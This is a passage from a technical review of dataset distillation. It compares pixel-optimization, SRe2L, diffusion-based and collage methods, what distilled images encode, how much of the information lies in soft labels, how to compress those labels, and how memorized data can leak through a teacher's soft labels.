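A better-trained teacher can make recovery harder. On TinyImageNet, training the teacher eight times as long reduced the student's accuracy from 37.9% to 23.9%. In *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of method loses information twice, first when a network compresses the data and then when the optimizer reconstructs images from the network. They report that SRe2L's accuracy on ImageNet-1K drops to 1.1% without the relabeling stage.

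The method also depends on batch normalization, which some architectures lack. Yin and colleagues had to add batch normalization layers to a vision transformer before using it as a teacher. Because every batch of synthetic images has the same target statistics, the images of a class tend to become similar. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) notes that using no real images in the recovery stage makes this worse.

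### Diffusion-based methods

All the methods so far optimize pixels directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Dataset Distillation* that these methods don't constrain how neighboring pixels relate, so the optimizer tends to change pixels independently and leaves fine-grained noise. They think this noise makes the images less useful for training other networks.

Pixel optimization also stops helping as the distilled set grows. In *Efficient Dataset Distillation via Minimax Diffusion*, Gu, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) observed that with more images per class, the optimizer changes each image less, so the results stay close to the starting photographs. On ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet with ten dog breeds, a ResNet-18 reached 46.2% accuracy when trained on 50 images per class made by distribution matching, compared with 47.9% when trained on the same number of randomly chosen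 photographs.

Diffusion models offer a way around both problems, because they produce natural-looking pictures from the start. Most of the models in this literature work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent code. During training, the algorithm mixes the latent code z₀ of a real image with random noise ε:

> zₜ = √āₜ · z₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

The number āₜ shrinks toward zero as t grows, so zₜ contains more noise. The model learns to predict ε from zₜ and the class label. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A decoder then turns the final code into pixels.

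Ordinary samples from a diffusion model aren't ideal as a small training set. Gu and colleagues found that the samples cluster in the densest parts of the real distribution, so they repeat a dog breed's most typical poses and omit rarer ones. Pulling the samples toward the average of the real images would make this worse, for the same reason that matching averages is a weakness of distribution matching.

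Gu and colleagues instead fine-tune the model with two extra loss terms. One pulls each generated latent code toward the least similar code in a memory of recent real images, which spreads the samples over the whole distribution. The other pushes each generated code away from the most similar one in a memory of recent generated codes, which discourages duplicates. On ImageWoof, at the same size as above, a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for images from the unmodified diffusion model.

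Fine-tuning the diffusion model and generating 100 images per class for a ten-class subset took less than an hour in total, whereas one pixel-based method took more than 90 hours to produce a set of that size. But the hour doesn't include the diffusion model's original training, because Gu and colleagues started from an existing model.

Later work left the model unchanged and steered the sampling. Chan-Santiago, Tirupattur and colleagues (2025), in *MGD³*, group the latent codes of each class's real images into as many clusters as they want synthetic images. They then generate one picture per cluster. At each denoising step, the model has a current guess ẑ₀ of the finished code, and the method nudges the sample in the direction

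> g = m − ẑ₀

where m is the center of the cluster. The nudging stops partway, after the overall content of the picture has settled, because continuing to the end produced visible flaws and images that fit their class less well.

Liu and colleagues describe influence-guided diffusion, a 2025 method that also uses gradient matching. It derives a score from gradient matching and uses it to steer each denoising step, so that the finished image is useful for training as well as realistic. Another option is to generate a large pool of images and select from it. *SAS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. *SAS* selects images that are close to the name of their own class, far from the names of other classes and different from one another.

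The diffusion approach goes against an early assumption of the field. Zhao and Bilen warned in 2021 that making synthetic images look real might limit how much a student could learn from each one. On ImageNet-1K, realism seems to have done little harm, perhaps because the alternative was noise that didn't help the student either.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from distillation. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports 60.1% accuracy for its own method with 50 images per class on ImageNet-1K, and 52.9% for plain samples from the underlying diffusion model, so most of the accuracy was available before any method-specific steering. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) leaves diffusion-based methods out of its main comparison because their generators have already learned from the full dataset.

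*IMS3* (2026) identifies two critical issues with diffusion-based distillation. The synthetic images don't cover enough of the real distribution, and the features that separate classes vary too little. Liu and colleagues argue that poor coverage is partly unavoidable. They assume that the more a real image resembles a training image, the more likely a network is to recognize it. Under that assumption, finding the best small training set amounts to matching the real distribution, which diffusion models already learn to do. But some real images resemble almost nothing else in the dataset, so a synthetic image that covers one of them covers little else. Distillation becomes inefficient as the synthetic set grows and has to cover such images. They therefore add selected real images to the synthetic ones, and report that this nearly halves a dataset with no loss of accuracy.

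### Methods in use in 2026

Much of the 2026 work on large image datasets uses diffusion models or builds on SRe2L. Li, Li and colleagues call diffusion models the dominant approach among methods that use a generator, and new variants appeared throughout the year. *DMGD* (May 2026) steers an existing model without further training, and *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation* followed in November.

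Researchers who build on SRe2L have focused on its uniform target statistics. In *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort each class's real images from easy to hard and divide them into groups, one for each synthetic image in the class. They then pass each group through the frozen teacher to compute its batch normalization statistics. The synthetic images made from these targets cover a wider range of difficulty.

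A smaller group of methods cuts the most informative patches out of real photographs and stitches them into new images, without optimization. Shang and colleagues start from such patches, then optimize the images to preserve the features of the originals. Their method skips the squeeze and recover stages and takes 80 minutes on one GPU to distill ImageNet-1K to ten images per class.

Researchers still use the older matching methods. Ma and colleagues list gradient, distribution and trajectory matching among the field's representative approaches, though they note that methods relying on bi-level optimization take a lot of computation. For tabular data, where standard image generators don't apply, *C²TC* (2026) treats matching parameters and matching distributions as the two main strategies. Researchers also still optimize images from pure noise, as *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* did on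 ImageNet-1K in November 2026.

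## What the synthetic images look like and what they encode

Distilled images can look like static, an abstract painting or an ordinary photograph. The table lists the main kinds of distilled set, from least to most recognizable.

| Kind of distilled set | What a person sees | Main cause of the look |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for one known initialization | Noise | Free pixels, which also encode the starting weights |
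| Backpropagation through time, starting from random pixels | Mostly gray images | Free pixels and no photograph to start from |
| Trajectory matching | Abstract pictures, many of them recognizable | Free pixels, but with photographs as the starting point |
| SRe2L | Pieces of the class repeated across the image | Pixels fitted to a teacher one random crop at a time |
| Optimized inputs to an image generator | Coherent but often unnatural pictures | The generator limits which images are possible |
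| Diffusion-based | Pictures that can pass for photographs | The generator has learned to produce natural images |
| Stitched crops | Collages of photographs | The pixels come from real images |

Here "free pixels" means that the optimizer can change each pixel separately.

### What makes an image recognizable

For some methods, the look of the synthetic images depends on their starting point. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used backpropagation through time to distill CIFAR-10 twice. The images that started from random values were very gray, while those that started from photographs had visible features of their classes. Both versions trained the usual student network about equally well.

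Other methods depend less on the starting images. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* normally starts from photographs, but starting from noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 24.3% to 22.9% with one image per class. In *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, images that started as noise ended up looking much like images that started as photographs.

An image's appearance can also depend on the stage of training it is meant for. When Wang and colleagues distilled images for networks with random starting weights, those for the first few training steps looked noisier than those for later steps.

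Larger sets tend to look more natural. With one image per class, trajectory matching has to fit everything that distinguishes a class into a single picture. With ten, the CIFAR-10 images show different types of car, and horses in different poses. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* that very small sets contain little more than color and vague shapes. In larger sets, each image stays closer to the photograph it started from.

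A recognizable image need not show what its class usually looks like. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* distilled the class "banana" twice from the same photographs, first alongside other fruits and then alongside other yellow things. The banana distilled with yellow things was clearly greener, because yellow didn't help distinguish bananas from the other classes. For a set of bird species, which share a body shape, the images had little structure and stored the differences between species as textures.

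Image generators offer more control over the look. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior*, kept the usual matching losses but optimized the inputs of a generator G instead of the pixels:

> S = {G(z) : z in Z}, where the optimizer changes only the codes Z

The optimizer can insert its codes at any layer of the generator. Later layers give it more freedom but make the images less realistic. For trajectory matching, a middle layer worked best. At 512 × 512 pixels, a macaw distilled by optimizing its pixels directly degenerated into fine, repetitive patterns, while the version from the generator was a coherent picture.

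The generator does not need to be trained on images of the classes. Cazenavette and colleagues also tried generators trained only on human faces or Pokémon, and one with random weights. On four of five ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the synthetic sets from all of these generators trained architectures not used in distillation better than sets made by optimizing pixels directly. On one subset, accuracy rose from 32.8% with directly optimized pixels to 40.3% with the untrained generator and 41.5% with a generator trained on ImageNet. Most of the benefit therefore came from the generator's structure, which prevents the pixels from varying independently. *Distill the Best, Ignore the Rest* (2024) describes a later method, LD3M, which replaced the generator with a modified diffusion model.

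The fine noise in free-pixel images is partly useful information. *DIVER* (2026) removes it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x into a code z and then rebuilds the image. Training such a network maximizes

> E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes codes that stray from a standard distribution. Encoding the noise would add a large penalty for a small gain in reconstruction accuracy, so the autoencoder drops it. The cleaned images trained the ConvNet less well but worked better for other architectures, so some of what looks like noise to a person was helping the ConvNet.

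The most natural-looking synthetic images are collages of photographs. An earlier method, RDED, takes random crops and uses a trained network to choose among them, but the crops often miss the object that the label names. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Shapley value to estimate how much each region contributes to a network's output. This value is the average change in output when the region is added to different combinations of the other regions. The resulting crops show the labeled object more reliably, so a person can at least check the label.

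### How networks respond to distilled images

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of what distilled images contain. They compared four distilled CIFAR-10 sets, each with 100 images (ten per class), made by backpropagation through time (the version that starts from photographs), distribution matching, gradient matching and trajectory matching. The student was a three-layer convolutional network trained for 300 steps.

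The first experiment reversed the usual test by training networks on real photographs and using them to classify the distilled images. Networks of four architectures did this well, though they were less accurate on images made by distribution matching and gradient matching. After 150 training steps, the three-layer network correctly classified all the images from backpropagation through time and trajectory matching. Its accuracy on the other two sets fluctuated between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, most distilled images also produced features similar to those of real images from the same class.

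Color values in a photograph lie between 0 and 1, but some values in distilled images fall outside that range. When Yang and colleagues clipped the images from backpropagation through time to the valid range, the student's accuracy fell from 58% to 44%. Ordinary image files and screens can't represent values outside the range, so someone who opens such an image sees an altered version, which may lack some of the information that the student uses.

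Distilled images also mix poorly with real ones. Yang and colleagues started with ten distilled images per class and added up to 250 random photographs per class. Adding between 2 and 50 photographs lowered accuracy in some cases, even though extra photographs clearly helped a student trained on photographs alone. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with two newer methods.

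Mixing real and synthetic images can work. Liu and colleagues built mixed sets in 2026 that did as well as the full data, but those sets were much larger, and the team chose the real images to fill gaps in the synthetic ones.

### The early-training account

Students trained on small distilled sets do worse than students trained on the full data, so the distilled sets must be missing something. Training on a distilled set may be like training on a small sample of the real data. It may instead be like training briefly on the full data, so that the student learns what a network normally learns at the start of training.

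Yang and colleagues tested these possibilities by comparing predictions. They trained 520 networks on random subsets containing 0.5% to 5% of the real images. For each distilled set, they kept the 20 to 30 networks whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the student's. They also trained a network on all the real images and stopped when it reached about the student's accuracy. They matched the accuracies because two accurate networks will agree on most images regardless of their training data.

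For all four methods, the student agreed more often with the early-stopped network than with the networks trained on small subsets. The stopping points were 35 steps for gradient matching, 40 for distribution matching, 90 for trajectory matching and 130 for backpropagation through time. Even 130 steps is only about two-thirds of one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images.

Access to the full data can't fully explain why the students agreed most with the early-stopped networks. It could contribute, because the distilled set and the early-stopped networks both draw on all 50,000 images, while a network trained on a small subset makes mistakes that depend on which images it happened to see. But Yang and colleagues also trained networks on all the images with strong weight decay, which limits what a network learns by keeping its weights small, and the students still agreed more with the early-stopped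 networks.

In a further experiment, a network being trained on photographs stopped improving on the distilled images after about 150 steps, although its accuracy on real test images kept rising. The plateau is weak evidence in the case of the two distilled sets where accuracy had already reached 100% and could not rise further.

In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. They trained a network on photographs and, at each step, estimated the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the loss on each distilled set. For the sets made by backpropagation through time and trajectory matching, the curvature rose above that of the real data between steps 50 and 150 and then fell to a low level. They interpret this low curvature as a sign that the network has already learned what it can from these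 images. The sum is also low at the very start of training, but that is because upward and downward curvature cancel out.

For distribution matching and gradient matching, the curvature fluctuated too much for them to draw a conclusion. In a more direct test, they trained the network on photographs for 300 steps, then on distilled images for another 300. Images from backpropagation through time and trajectory matching raised its accuracy by less than 2%, while images from the other two methods lowered it by 5–7%.

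The account applies best to small sets. With one image per class, the curvature for backpropagation through time peaked at about step 50. With 50 images per class, it peaked after step 100 and fell more slowly, so larger sets seem to capture more of the training run.

Guo and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect. They trained teachers for 40 epochs and matched either the first or second half of the trajectories. Early trajectories worked better for small sets and late ones for large sets. Matching early training blurred the objects into their backgrounds and changed the colors, while matching late training added fine detail, such as the texture of a dog's coat. Guo and colleagues attribute this to networks learning easy patterns before hard ones.

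With 1,000 images per class, a fifth of CIFAR-10, their method reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset. It also optimized soft labels, so the result is not due to the images alone. But a distilled set that does as well as the full dataset must encode more than what a network learns in the first moments of training.

A 2026 theoretical result helps explain why early training compresses so well. Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations...*, study networks with two layers. Their inputs have d dimensions, but the correct output depends on only r directions among them. They prove that distilling the first phase of training moves each synthetic point from its random start x₀ to approximately

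> x₁ ∝ H · x₀

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the correct function, and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the inputs have three dimensions and the output depends only on the square of the first. H then has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else. A random start of (0.3, −0.5, 0.8) becomes a multiple of (0.6, 0, 0), so the distillation has removed everything except the direction that matters.

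About r² such points, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the first phase, regardless of d. When r is 1, a single point can be enough. In an experiment with r = 1, Kinoshita and colleagues used the distilled point to help a network learn a different function of the same direction, and the network needed few new examples. The second phase of distillation, which reconstructs the network's final layer, depends more on the architecture.

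They say that their result confirms earlier findings, including those of Yang and colleagues, that distilled sets encode the beginning of training. The result supports these findings only in part. Their procedure builds a separate distilled set for each phase of training, so the proof shows that the early phase can fit into a few points, but not that ordinary methods, which build one set for the whole run, store mainly that phase.

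Recent diffusion-based sets also contain few hard examples. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* measured difficulty by the average probability a network gave to an image's correct class over 50 training epochs. It classed only 2.6% of its own distilled images as hard, about twice the share for influence-guided diffusion. This fits the early-training account, since networks tend to learn easy examples first, but the experiment did not test that account directly.

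### Reading an image through its influence

If a person can't tell what a distilled image contains, another approach is to remove it and see what the student no longer learns. The influence of a distilled image on a test image is the change in the student's loss on the test image when the distilled image is left out:

> influence = loss without the distilled image − loss with it

If the student's loss on a photograph of a truck is 0.9 without a certain distilled image and 0.6 with it, the influence is 0.3, which means the image helps the student recognize that truck. A negative influence means the image makes recognition worse.

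Researchers usually approximate a training example's influence, because retraining a network once per example takes too much computation on a large dataset. The approximation can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues had only 100 distilled images per set, so they could measure influence exactly by retraining the student without each image in turn.

Influence scores from two runs with different random seeds correlated strongly, so they were not an accident of one run. They also correlated moderately well with scores measured by adding each distilled image to 100 real photographs instead of to the other 99 distilled images. Influence was only weakly related to visual similarity, as measured by a trained network's features, so a search for the most similar photographs would not have given the same answer.

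To turn the influence scores into descriptions, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe the object and background in each real image. They read the answers for the most strongly influenced images and listed recurring attributes, such as "yellow" or "parking lot". Then, for each distilled image, they ranked the real test images by influence score and measured how consistently images with a given attribute came near the top.

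Yellow cars ranked notably high for two car images from backpropagation through time and one from trajectory matching. Students trained on the sets from these two methods also recognized yellow cars somewhat better than students trained on the other sets. Other images from backpropagation through time corresponded to cars in parking lots, planes on the ground, birds in a blue sky, frogs on dark or muddy backgrounds, and boats near forests. One airplane image from trajectory matching covered more than one concept, helping with both airliners over the ocean and red biplanes.

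Yang and colleagues also checked whether synthetic images contain information about other classes, such as whether a synthetic car image helps the student recognize ships. They found no more of this information than in random real photographs.

These descriptions are incomplete. The list of attributes came from the most strongly influenced images, which favors concepts that are easy to name, and the published table covers nine notable examples out of 100. Leaving out one image at a time can also miss the combined effect of several images. That effect may be large, since random subsets of distilled sets performed poorly in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

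*Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (2025) proposes a form of distillation that weights examples by their influence.

Distilled images are therefore unreadable mainly to humans. Networks trained on photographs can classify them, and retraining tests can recover some of their content in ordinary words. But all four sets in these experiments had visible class features or came from methods that usually produce them, so the evidence may not apply to the pure noise that results from a known initialization. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* reports that such images do not train networks well from other starting weights, so other networks may extract little from them.

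Retraining tests can reveal an effect only if the inspector has test images on which it appears. Measuring each distilled image's exact influence also requires a separate training run for each one, which is easy for 100 small images but would mean 10,000 runs for ImageNet-1K at ten images per class.

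## How much of the information sits in the labels

A student network learns from a distilled set's labels as well as its images. On large datasets, most of the student's accuracy comes from information in the labels, which someone who inspects only the images will not see.

### Learning labels together with images

The original method used fixed hard labels, which Sucholutsky and Schonlau replaced with learned ones in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*. With S for the synthetic images, Y for their labels and T for the real data, the one-step version of the task is:

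> find the S, Y and η that minimize L(θ₀ − η · ∇L(θ₀, S, Y), T)

The labels start as hard labels, which worked better than random values, and the optimizer adjusts them along with the pixels. Some label values become negative.

In one MNIST set optimized for known starting weights, the label of the image for "9" ended up with 2.45 for 9, 1.03 for 4 and −1.32 for 3, or about 51%, 12% and 1% as probabilities. Training on this image therefore also gives the network some information about 4s, which resemble 9s.

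A network trained on ten images with learned labels reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.8% for the original method. With 100 images on CIFAR-10, learned labels raised accuracy from 54.0% to 60.0% when the starting weights were known and from 36.8% to 39.8% when they were random.

Learned labels also work with fewer images than classes. Training on five images was enough to reach 91.6% accuracy on the ten MNIST digits. With hard labels, five of the digits would have had no example.

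One point can help teach a classifier two classes. For example, suppose a point at position 0 on a line is labeled 60% red and 40% green, and a point at position 1 is labeled 40% green and 60% blue. The classifier predicts the class at any position between the points by mixing their labels, giving more weight to the closer one.

| Position | Red | Green | Blue | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
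| 0.2 | 48% | 40% | 12% | red |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 30% | green |
| 0.8 | 12% | 40% | 48% | blue |

Green is the predicted class in the middle third of the line, although neither point's label ranks it highest. Sucholutsky and Schonlau similarly use a nearest-neighbor classifier to separate three classes with two points.

### Real photographs with a teacher's labels

Many later methods get their soft labels from a teacher. To find out how much the synthetic images contribute, Qin and colleagues replaced them with random photographs from the training set and had a teacher label those. In one version, each photograph got a single soft label. In the other, they copied SRe2L's labeling stage, which gave each photograph 300 soft labels, one for each of 300 altered versions. The alterations include CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another.

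The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K.

| Training set | 1 image per class | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs, hard labels | 0.6% | 3.9% | 20.4% | 37.8% |
| Random photographs, one soft label each | 6.6% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Random photographs, 300 soft labels each | 1.6% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| SRe2L's synthetic images, 300 soft labels each | 2.9% | 21.3% | 46.8% | 57.0% |

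At 50 images per class, better labels raised the accuracy of random photographs from 20.4% to 54.3%. SRe2L's synthetic images, with the same kind of labels, reached 46.8%. Photographs with only one soft label each still matched SRe2L.

Qin and colleagues took the SRe2L figures from the original paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. But in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) trained on both distilled sets and random photographs themselves, and also found that the random photographs did better, at 58.1% against 52.6%. Mittal and colleagues (2026) say their results strongly support those of Qin and colleagues.

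The images still have to be suitable for the teacher to label. Dey and colleagues note that soft labels would not make an arbitrary set of images, such as random noise, useful for training.

### What a soft label contains

Small training sets work best with labels from a poorly trained teacher. On TinyImageNet, Qin and colleagues saved the teacher after every epoch and tested the labels from each version. With one image per class, the best labels came from a teacher trained for 11 epochs, which was only 19.2% accurate. With 50 images per class, they came from a teacher trained for 90 epochs, which was 38.1% accurate.

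One of the training photographs shows a German shepherd. The teacher's top guess was "bison" after 11 epochs, with a probability of 2%, then "brown bear" after 20 epochs, and the correct breed only by epoch 50. A person checking the epoch-11 label would reject it, but labels from the teacher at that epoch trained the best student at one image per class. Presumably the student benefits from learning that the picture belongs with large, furry animals.

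Early labels also spread their probability more evenly, which could be the real reason they work. Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature τ in the formula that turns a teacher's scores z into probabilities:

> probability of class k = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A higher temperature makes the label more even. With scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at τ = 1, and 62% and 38% at τ = 4. Raising the temperature improved the students at ten images per class but did not change the best stopping point for the teacher. Teachers stopped early therefore seem to provide different information, as well as more even labels.

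In a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues on ImageWoof with one image per class, labels from a teacher's tenth epoch worked better than labels from a fully trained teacher. With 10 or 50 images per class, the fully trained teacher's labels worked better.

Qin and colleagues tested which values in a soft label matter by sorting them from largest to smallest, swapping the value in position i with the smallest one, and training a student on the result. They repeated this for every position. Swapping one of the top values clearly hurt the student's performance at every set size, while values further down behaved like noise. At one image per class, the top value mattered less than in larger sets, probably because the top prediction of a teacher from early in training is so often wrong.

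Swapping one value at a time can miss the combined effect of many small values. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues kept only the largest values of each label and set the rest to zero. The teacher, trained for seven epochs, had reached 11% accuracy. A student needed about 10 images per class to match that accuracy when the labels kept all 200 values, and about 40 when they kept only the top 32.

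Soft labels can therefore make up for missing images. Qin and colleagues combined the best teachers for different set sizes and fitted a curve to the accuracy on TinyImageNet:

> with hard labels: accuracy = (IPC / 29.9)^0.077 − 0.8
>
> with soft labels: accuracy = (6.04 · IPC / 29.9)^0.077 − 0.8

The curves differ only by a factor of 6.04 in the number of images, so ten images per class with soft labels train a student about as well as 60 with hard labels. This reduction depends on choosing the right teacher for each training set size. With the seven-epoch teacher, students trained on hard labels overtook those trained on soft labels as the set grew.

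One experiment compares removing a class's images with removing its label values. In the first case, the student never sees an image of the class, but the labels of all other images keep their values for it. In the second, the student sees the class's images with their full labels, but the value for that class is set to zero in every other image's label.

Accuracy on the class dropped only a little without its pictures, but without its label values it fell to 0% at one image per class and began to catch up only at 50. This extends what Hinton and colleagues found when they removed the 3s from MNIST. The comparison isn't quite even, because setting the label values to zero also trains the student to rule the class out for all the other pictures, as a hard label does. But the small drop without the pictures doesn't depend on this, and it means that searching the pictures can't establish which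 classes a model will learn to recognize.

### Learned labels compared with a teacher's labels

Teacher-made labels work well, but a teacher may not be necessary. To test this, Qin and colleagues kept a set of random photographs fixed and optimized only their labels, using backpropagation through time, which doesn't train a teacher. They then compared the learned labels with the averaged labels of ten teachers at each epoch of the teachers' training.

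With one image per class, the learned labels were closest to the teachers' labels from about epoch 13, near the best stopping point of epoch 11. With ten images per class, they were closest to the teachers' labels from about epoch 25. Qin and colleagues conclude that distillation recovers the labels of an early-stopped teacher, and that informative labels require a teacher's knowledge. This fits Yang and colleagues' evidence that small distilled sets reproduce the early part of training.

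But the match is only approximate. At one image per class, the learned labels trained a student to 13.5% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for the averaged teachers' labels, so the learned labels must contain something the teachers' labels lack. At ten images per class, the teachers' labels did better, reaching 30.1% compared with 25.0% for the learned labels. The best stopping point for a single teacher at this size was epoch 50 instead of 25.

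Learning labels by trajectory matching barely helped, reaching 10.3% at ten images per class compared with 7.3% for hard labels. Qin and colleagues think this is because a student trained on soft labels follows a different path from teachers trained on hard ones, so the teachers' path is the wrong target.

### Where the pixels matter

When the original dataset is small and the distilled set is very small, optimized images clearly beat photographs with soft labels. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues' synthetic images gave 53.2% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for random photographs with one soft label each. Trajectory matching reached 46.3% without optimizing any labels, so optimizing only the pixels can more than double the accuracy obtained with photographs.

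The advantage shrinks as sets grow or the number of classes rises. On CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class, Feng and colleagues' method scored 75.3%, against 62.1% for the photographs. On TinyImageNet it scored 20.1% against 7.6% at one image per class, but at ten images per class the photographs were ahead, with 27.2% against 24.4%. One likely reason is that a label for 200 classes can describe many more resemblances than a label for ten classes, which has only ten values.

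Pairing heavily optimized images with a teacher's labels doesn't combine the advantages of both. Qin and colleagues tried this with images that Feng and colleagues' method had optimized from random noise, and found that teachers trained on photographs classified them poorly. Yang and colleagues had found that such teachers classify distilled images well, but the images they tested started as photographs.

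In 2026, Shang and colleagues took two distillation methods that normally don't use teacher labels and had a teacher relabel the images at different stages of distillation. The new labels helped mainly at the very beginning, when the images were still close to the photographs they had started from. Later they helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The teacher's labels become less reliable as the optimizer moves the images away from the data the teacher was trained on.

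### The size of the labels

With 300 soft labels per image and two bytes per value, the labels of a distilled set need this much storage:

> label storage = images × 300 × classes × 2 bytes

For ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class, the soft labels take 50,000 × 300 × 1,000 × 2 bytes, or about 28 GB. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (Abbasi, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2026) puts the SRe2L images at 0.74 GB. At the same size per image, all 1.28 million training images would take about 19 GB, which is less than the distilled set's labels. A single soft label per image would take 0.1 GB.

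The ratio of label storage to image storage grows with the number of classes. *Hard Labels In!* reports 1,170 MB of labels for 40 MB of images on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (Xiao and He, 2026) reports 1,285 GB of labels for 5 GB of images on a version of ImageNet-21K with 10,450 classes, at 20 images per class.

Xiao and He think the methods need so many labels because the synthetic images of a class are too similar. The student then has to train on many altered versions of each image, and each version needs its own label. They make the images more varied by matching batch normalization statistics separately for each class. They also store labels for only some of the altered versions and keep only the largest scores in each label. The temperature applied to the stored labels gradually falls during training,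 so the student gets a somewhat different signal each time a label is reused.

At 50 images per class on ImageNet-1K, this cut label storage from over 29 GB to 0.38 GB, less than the images take up. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 49.6%, still above the 46.8% that SRe2L reaches with all its labels.

Abbasi and colleagues compress the labels with a learned code. A small network turns each label into a new list of numbers, cuts the list into segments, and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a shared codebook. For each label, the distilled set stores only the positions of those entries. In one setting, with 40 segments and 512 codebook entries, each position takes 9 bits, so each label takes 360 bits, or 45 bytes instead of 2,000.

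The table shows results for SRe2L's images on ImageNet-1K, at ten images per class, when only the labels change. The last column is for an earlier method by Xiao and He that deletes the labels of randomly chosen batches.

| Label compression | Learned code | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 10 times | 33.2% | 18.9% |
| 20 times | 31.7% | 16.0% |
| 40 times | 28.3% | 11.4% |
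| 100 times | 21.0% | 6.9% |
| 200 times | 12.5% | 3.5% |

The labels contain a lot of redundancy, since compressing them to a tenth of their size barely lowers accuracy. But some of the small values in a label matter. On another set of images, keeping only the 15 largest values per label lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 20.1%, while the learned code lowered it only to 36.3% at the same compression.

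Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a soft label for one token needs a value for every token in the vocabulary. For a training set with about 1.2 million response tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, Abbasi and colleagues calculated that the labels would take up 112 GB. They reduced this to 200 MB by keeping only the 20 largest values in each label and encoding those. Students trained on the compressed labels did about as well as students trained by ordinary knowledge distillation.

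### Memorized data in soft labels

A teacher's labels may also pass on information it memorized about individual training examples. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated this effect using data with no pattern to learn. They generated random inputs, assigned each a random class, and trained a teacher until it had memorized them all. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Since the classes were random, any above-chance accuracy had to come from information passed on by the teacher.

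In a small test with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, students trained on 60% of the examples with hard labels got about 30% of the held-out examples right, which is roughly chance. Students trained on soft labels got about 50%. In a similar test with 20 classes, students got about 6% right with hard labels and 66% with soft labels.

A simple teacher shows how this is possible. Suppose it scores an input (x₁, x₂) as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The student is trained on two scores, 2 for (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −2). Only the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 fit both, so the student copies the teacher exactly and correctly gives the hidden input (−3, 1) a score of −2, which means "B". If the student were trained only on the answers "A" and "B" for the first two inputs, many other weights would fit. With w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1, for example, it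 would wrongly put the hidden input in "A".

Each score gives the student one equation, so the student needs about d examples to identify a linear teacher with d weights. The teacher can memorize up to about 2d random examples, so a student that sees more than half of them can recover all the others for some range of dataset sizes. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this with d = 1,600. Students that saw 80% of the examples got at least 99% of the hidden fifth right once the teacher had memorized about 2,000 examples. With somewhat fewer examples, students recovered part of the hidden data.

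The effect also appeared in larger networks. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorize 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

They also repeated the removal experiment of Qin and colleagues in networks with one hidden layer. Accuracy on a class's hidden examples stayed high when the class's other examples were removed, but collapsed when its values were removed from the remaining labels. Deleting even the smallest value in every label did damage when the student would otherwise have copied the teacher exactly. They suggest that keeping only the largest values, as some compression methods do, may prevent this kind of leakage.

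These experiments used synthetic data, and the students usually had the same architecture as the teacher. The students also saw a large share of the teacher's examples, whereas a distilled set has far fewer images than the original data. But the number of label values may matter more than the number of images. The SRe2L labels at 50 images per class contain 15 billion values, and a ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights. Solving for the weights of such a network is much harder than for a linear model, so having more values than weights doesn't prove that the labels reveal the teacher.

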